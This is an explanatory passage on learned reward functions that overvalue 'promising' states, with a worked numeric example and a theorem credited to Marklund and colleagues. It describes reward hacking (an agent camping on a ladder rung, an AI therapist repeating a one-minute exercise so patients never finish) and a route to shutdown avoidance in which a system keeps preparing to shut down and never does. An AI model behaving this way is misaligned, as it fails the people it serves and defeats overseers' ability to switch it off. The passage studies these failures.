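Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The agent waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the means and one at the end. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is earn −1 per step by staying at the means forever.

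The *long-run value* of a situation is how much more reward an agent can eventually get by starting there instead of in the waiting state. The means has a long-run value of about 97, since the long wait is over and the big reward is one step away. Suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value.

| Situation | True reward | Long-run value | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
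| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The learned reward is still far higher for the end than for the means. But a full round now earns (1.9 + 100.0) / 102, or about 1.0 per step, while staying at the means earns 1.9 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means, and gets the worst possible result by the true standard. With these numbers, this happens once long-run value makes up a little over 2% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that it happens with any fixed share, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

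The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often return to high-reward situations and can easily stay in a promising situation that is itself unrewarding. They cite an agent that learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from human preferences. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because the learned reward favoured being close to success.

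That agent may not have valued the ladder as B values light. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt it as its goal. Simple trained responses could also have kept this agent on the top rung, with the same result for the player. The difference would show if someone blocked the usual way up, because an agent that valued the top rung would look for another way.

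Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward is high for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

Marklund and colleagues also describe an unusual route to an AI system that avoids being shut down. In the standard argument, the system stays on because it can't achieve its goal otherwise. In their case, users want the system to shut down, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step toward doing so, which it can collect only while it is running. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but the learned reward favours preparing to shut down. The system could learn to repeat the first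 steps and never take the last one without representing staying on as useful.
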